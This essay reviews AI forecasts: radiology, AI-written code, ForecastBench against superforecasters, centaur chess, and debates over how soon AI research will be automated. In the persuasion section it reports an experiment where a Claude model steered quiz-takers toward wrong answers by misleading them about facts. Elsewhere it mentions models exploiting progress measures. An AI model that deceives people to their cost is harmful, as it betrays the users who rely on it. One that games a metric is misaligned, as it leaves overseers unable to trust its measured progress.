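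Hinton's remark combined a forecast with advice. As a forecast about reading images it was premature, but software working alone has since done about as well as two radiologists in at least one Swedish screening study. The advice to stop training radiologists was much worse. An American doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have finished around 2021, when Hinton thought the software would be better than radiologists, and would have found hospitals short of them. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis. Radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals have ordered more scans.

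### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, gives the window as six to nine months, but both periods had ended by the end of 2025. Kahn judges the forecast largely true for Anthropic but false for code overall. In most other businesses, AI was writing about 20 to 40 per cent of code, up from almost nothing three years earlier.

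Early adopters barely change the overall share of code that AI writes. If AI writes 90 per cent of the code at companies that produce a twentieth of the world's code, and 30 per cent everywhere else, it writes 33 per cent overall.

Amodei defended the forecast in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that it had come true at Anthropic and that people had read too much into it. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* agrees with much of what Amodei says about the pace of progress but calls the forecast "clearly wrong". If a forecast is meant to apply to only one company, the forecaster should name that company when making it.

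Amodei has other forecasts outstanding. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he said that within six to twelve months AI models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. That window closes next month. He also expects AI as capable as all humans by early 2028, and the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He puts the job losses later because he expects companies to take time to adopt what the models can do. He now separates what AI can do from how quickly companies adopt it, two questions that his forecast about code combined. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in May that his account of the job losses has been shifting.

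Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be much slower. They point out that although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, from July 2026, Narayanan still expected the effects of AI to take decades. The difference between Anthropic and other businesses supports his view that there is a lag. It gives less support to a lag of decades, since AI's share of code rose from almost nothing to 20 or 40 per cent in three years, which is fast compared with the adoption of electricity.

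### Can AI out-forecast people?

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that chance limits how well anyone can predict, and that trained people are already close to that limit. If so, AI can match trained people but can't do much better.

The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, using the Brier score:

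Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower average scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

In October 2025 superforecasters led the best model by 0.017. Models had improved by 0.015 in the previous year, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that they would draw level in November 2026, give or take about a year. They did so slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had expected the race to take 10 to 15 years and the economist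 Tyler Cowen one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

One weakness of the result is that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute compares them with newer systems by adjusting for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to records helps more than judgment. This point is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the comparison.

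Good Judgment also reports a worry that, with so many systems entering, one will eventually do well by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the superforecasters by luck, at least one would do so 64 per cent of the time. Something like this may have happened in the spring. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking in March, but only one still was in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

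About half the dispute concerns questions that the benchmark takes from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the market's estimate, which is its price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than this price and that none reliably beat it. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored most of them. The best AI system and the superforecasters both came close to the price, but their similar results don't show how well either would do without seeing it.

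Some earlier claims about AI forecasting relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported accuracy on ForecastBench that was statistically indistinguishable from that of expert forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, concluded that none had yet ruled out luck or leakage. Leakage occurs when a system finds an article written after the event.

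Live contests avoid leakage. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems answered about 50 questions on current events. People took the first two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The article estimates that the best AI systems scored about 31 on Metaculus's scale in July, compared with 36 for the site's professional forecasters. At the recent improvement rate of 0.9 points a month, the AI systems would catch up in under six months.

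Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people has held so far, because AI has only drawn level. They also specified political events and teams of people with simple tools, who are harder to beat than the typical superforecaster on a mixture of questions. But the prediction looks less secure than it did a year ago. If chance sets the limit, AI systems should now level off near the best people. Astral Codex Ten predicts a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove the two-year gap from the comparison.

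### Persuasion at a cost

The companion prediction is harder to check because most experiments ask people to change their minds when they have nothing to lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one evaluation in which the most expensive thing a model tried to get people to do was give a £20 bonus to charity. Many people give to charity anyway, so success would not show that a model could persuade someone to do something harmful to themselves.

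An experiment published in 2025 by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer. People took a quiz for money while a persuader, either a person or a Claude model, tried to steer them towards particular answers. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding, but the model was more persuasive, including when it argued for wrong answers and so reduced the quiz-takers' earnings.

That counts somewhat against the prediction, but the sums were small and the human persuaders had no special training. The quiz-takers also lost money because the model misled them about facts, and persuading someone to give up money knowingly is a different skill. A fairer test would compare AI with experienced salespeople or fraud investigators, with substantial losses at stake. Ethics committees would have good reason to refuse such a test because of those losses.

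### Centaur chess as a model for work

Economists brought Kasparov's formula about weak players with a better process to a wide audience. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee used freestyle chess in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) to argue that workers should race with machines instead of against them. Cowen made freestyle chess a central example in *Average Is Over* (2013), which predicted high earnings for people who work well with intelligent machines. The essay *How To Become A Centaur* also argues against seeing people and AI as opponents in a game that only one can win.

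This has held up fairly well as advice about skills, since skill with engines did count for more than skill at chess. But the future it described has not proved stable, because a person can now add very little to a chess engine. Cowen anticipated this sooner than most, asking on his blog in November 2013 whether the turning point in freestyle chess was near.

Chess is a poor guide to employment in other fields, because professional players earn their living by playing other people, and spectators still pay to watch them even though a chess program on a phone can beat them. A bank has no such reason to keep an analyst whose work a program does better, so the survival of professional chess doesn't suggest that the analyst's job is safe. The end of centaur chess is no better a guide, because it put hardly anyone out of work.

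### Human, cyborg and AI periods

*Cyborg Periods*, a post from the research group ACS, generalizes the chess story into a model with three periods. In a field's human period, people clearly outperform AI. In its cyborg period, which corresponds to the centaur phase in chess, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In its AI period, AI outperforms people, and adding a person helps little or does harm.

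Fields change at different times. The post placed chess and Go in the AI period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and running a company in the human period. Some fields might skip the cyborg period, and others might never leave it. The post argues that this period matters most for safety, because people working with AI have more power than people had before, and AI is not yet so powerful that people can't change course. The order in which fields change also matters. If AI improves cooperation between governments before it speeds up AI research, people will be better able to manage that research.

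A comment under the post proposes a test based on how someone should divide a $1,000 project budget between human labour and AI. In the human period all of it should go to people, and in the AI period all of it should go to AI, because spending even one dollar on a person would make the result worse. In the cyborg period the best division includes both, and would still include both if the price of either changed tenfold.

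Suppose a software company has $1,000 for checking its code, and an engineer costs $100 an hour. The engineer's first hour prevents $300 worth of faults, the second $150 and the third $80. Each $100 of AI checking prevents $120 worth. The company should buy two hours of the engineer's time and spend the other $800 on AI. If better AI prevented $350 worth of faults for each $100, the company should not hire the engineer at all, even though the engineer is as good as before.

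The example also fails the comment's stricter condition. At $1,000 an hour, the engineer's first hour would prevent only $30 worth of faults for each $100 of pay, so the company would drop the engineer. Whether a field is in its cyborg period can therefore depend on wages and the price of computing as well as on ability.

Commenters disagreed about the value of a human partner to a chess engine. One argued that a person with an engine can never do worse than the engine alone, since the person can always play its move. Another replied that $1 million of extra computing power would probably help more than the best human partner. The first argument holds even if the person only copies the engine's moves. Comparing partners and computing power by cost avoids this problem, because a partner who only copies moves still has to be paid. But the comparison gives no clear answer in correspondence chess,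 where neither a better player nor a better computer adds many points.

The test also applies poorly to the work of deciding a project's purpose. According to the comment, people who supply preferences and feedback would stay valuable in the AI period, but it leaves open where to count them.

### The argument from chess

Many people now use chess to argue that any partnership with AI is temporary. In full the argument is:

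1. For a time, teams of people and engines played better than either alone.
2. That time ended because engines kept improving and people did not.
3. AI in other fields is improving too.
4. Those fields resemble chess in the ways that mattered.
5. So AI alone will overtake teams in those fields as well.

Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* reports that in February 2026 Amodei said software engineering was in its centaur phase, and thought the phase might be "very brief", perhaps only a few years. In an interview with *The New York Times* that month, he said the phase in chess lasted 15 to 20 years, and that demand for engineers might even rise during software's centaur phase.

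The pseudonymous writer Gwern had made a harsher version of the argument in a 2018 discussion of AlphaZero. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) summarises it as the claim that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. Taken literally, this is already doubtful, since *Cyborg Periods* counts global supply chains as a field where people and machines have worked best together for decades.

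The first two premises are weaker than they sound. Nobody properly tested a human-engine team against the same engine playing alone, and as engines improved, draws became so common that a human contribution would hardly show in the results. Software has no equivalent of a draw, so a small human contribution there could stay visible and worth paying for much longer.

The third premise has the best support, at least where answers can be checked. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts that they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and that in autumn 2026 one solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids in 88 hours.

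Most objections are to the fourth premise. Chess has fixed rules, and everyone agrees who won. But a software company's customers, suppliers and legal duties change from year to year, and a program can pass every test and still be the wrong product.

Chess also gives an engine fast feedback at almost no risk. AlphaZero learned the game in hours by playing itself, whereas developers of driverless cars needed more than two decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, because a car has to learn on real roads, where mistakes can do serious harm. Feedback in science can be slower still. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of planets circling the sun at first predicted less accurately than Ptolemy's earth-centred one. A system that learned only from the accuracy of its predictions would have kept the wrong theory.

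Chess players agree on what they are trying to achieve, but a hospital has to choose between shorter waiting lists and longer appointments, and its patients want different things.

Of these differences, slow feedback and changing rules delay AI but may not stop it. Driverless cars, for example, did eventually carry passengers. Disagreement about goals could preserve a human role permanently, but that role would be to decide what the AI should do, and people could keep it even if they added nothing to the work itself. The argument therefore applies more strongly to partners, who share the work, than to people with final authority.

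Someone objected that chess and Go, which have few options and full information, are a poor guide to the rest of human life. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from these games first. On this account, optimists drew the analogy while it suited them and dropped it when engines pulled ahead. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't repair the fourth premise. If chess is a poor guide to other work, both the optimists of 2013 and the pessimists of today were wrong to rely on it.

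### How long the centaur phase lasted

Estimates for chess range from barely a decade to about 20 years because people choose different events to mark the beginning and the end.

| Beginning | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, Kasparov's first match with engines on both sides | 2006, an engine without human help wins the main round of a freestyle tournament | 8 |
| 1998, the same match | 2008, the last PAL/CSS tournament | 10 |
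| 1998, the same match | 2017, the start of the latest correspondence games Edwards credits to human ideas | 19 |
| 1997, Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 2017, AlphaZero appears | 20 |

None of these endings marks when people stopped helping. The 2006 result came from faster games than usual, 2008 is only when a series of events ended, and AlphaZero's arrival is better evidence about engines than about their human partners. Gwern estimated that the phase lasted barely a decade, and thought it would have been even shorter if research on computer chess had not slowed after Deep Blue. If that is right, the length of the phase depends partly on how hard people try to end it, and companies are now trying much harder to automate software than anyone tried to improve chess engines in 2000.

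Gwern estimated that in Go, a human partner could help a program for a year at best, between AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 and its win over Ke Jie in May 2017. The evidence is thinner than for chess. Two professionals played with AlphaGo as a partner at the 2017 event, but each side had one, so it is impossible to tell from the game whether a professional helped or hindered. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a flaw that another program had discovered. A person who knew about that flaw would have been a useful partner six years after the period had supposedly ended.

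Two cases show that a centaur phase can end and that its length can vary at least tenfold, but they give almost no basis for predicting how long the next one will last. By 2026, the centaur phase in software had already lasted longer than Gwern's figure for Go, since *Cyborg Periods* placed programming in its middle period in 2023.

Two cases also do not show that every centaur phase ends. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from few observations, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. Two endings in two fields give (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or a 75 per cent chance that the phase ends in the next field. But the formula assumes that the fields are a fair sample, and people cite chess and Go because the phase ended there. They seldom count fields where it continues, such as supply chains. Including one such field lowers the estimate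 to (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 60 per cent, and each further one would lower it again. However, counting these fields as failures may make the estimate too low, because their centaur phases could still end.

### Patel, Erdil and the next few years

By November 2026 the dispute had moved from individual fields to AI research itself, because AI that improves AI could end the centaur phase in many fields at once. Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but on 13 November he announced that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

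His main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. He accepts that AI has done best on well-defined problems and has shown little ability to invent new fields. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mostly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, which it can measure. Many promising ideas also come from combining known ones with great persistence, which suits current models. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because it used AI in its research.

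In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) does not think AI is close to replacing most workers. He says it is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. The forecast depends on narrow progress in AI research producing broad progress elsewhere. As a precedent, he offers the transformer, which researchers developed for translation and which now underlies language models in general. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is defining a measure of progress that a model can't exploit, and that Patel had skipped this step. Patel suggested several measures, including how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, but a model could improve on all of them and still be poor at work that nobody has learned to score.

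Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, with whom he spoke in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion in AI research will lead to AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil doubts that better software alone, with a fixed supply of computing power, can keep speeding up research for long. His median date for full automation is 2040.

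Other evidence is divided in the same way. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Ramez Naam's argument that AI automates only short pieces of research and that each advance requires more computing power and money than the last. METR, by contrast, guesses that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but its estimate relies on the company's internal measure of capability and on data outsiders can't see.

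Both men have moved towards earlier dates. Erdil had previously expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". Before that, he had been too optimistic. In *Grant Sanderson*, he recalls suggesting around 2023 that an AI able to win Olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. AI has since won gold but still cannot do everything a person can. His present argument again infers broad ability from success in mathematics, though it now includes automated AI research as the step linking the two.

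Some results in the next two years would favour one view over the other:

| What to watch | Would favour Patel | Would favour Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| AI research with a fixed amount of computing power | keeps getting faster | speeds up, then slows |
| Cost of each further advance | stable or falling | rising steeply |
| An unfamiliar video game | AI masters it in about as many hours as a person | AI wins only after far more practice |
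| Work without a clear score, such as editing a video | improves along with mathematics and code | lags well behind |

The video game example shows that such tests need careful wording. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by the end of 2027, so a win alone would not count against him. He also expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by then. If either prediction fails, even the slower view will have overestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance.

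Whether an AI surpasses every expert before 2029 would be only limited evidence about which forecaster to believe. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the chance at 50 per cent, Erdil puts it at 20, and an observer today finds the two equally credible. If no AI does so by then, the observer should become about 62 per cent confident in Erdil's view (80/130), because Erdil gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance and Kokotajlo gave it 50. If one does, the observer should become about 71 per cent confident in Kokotajlo's view (50/70).
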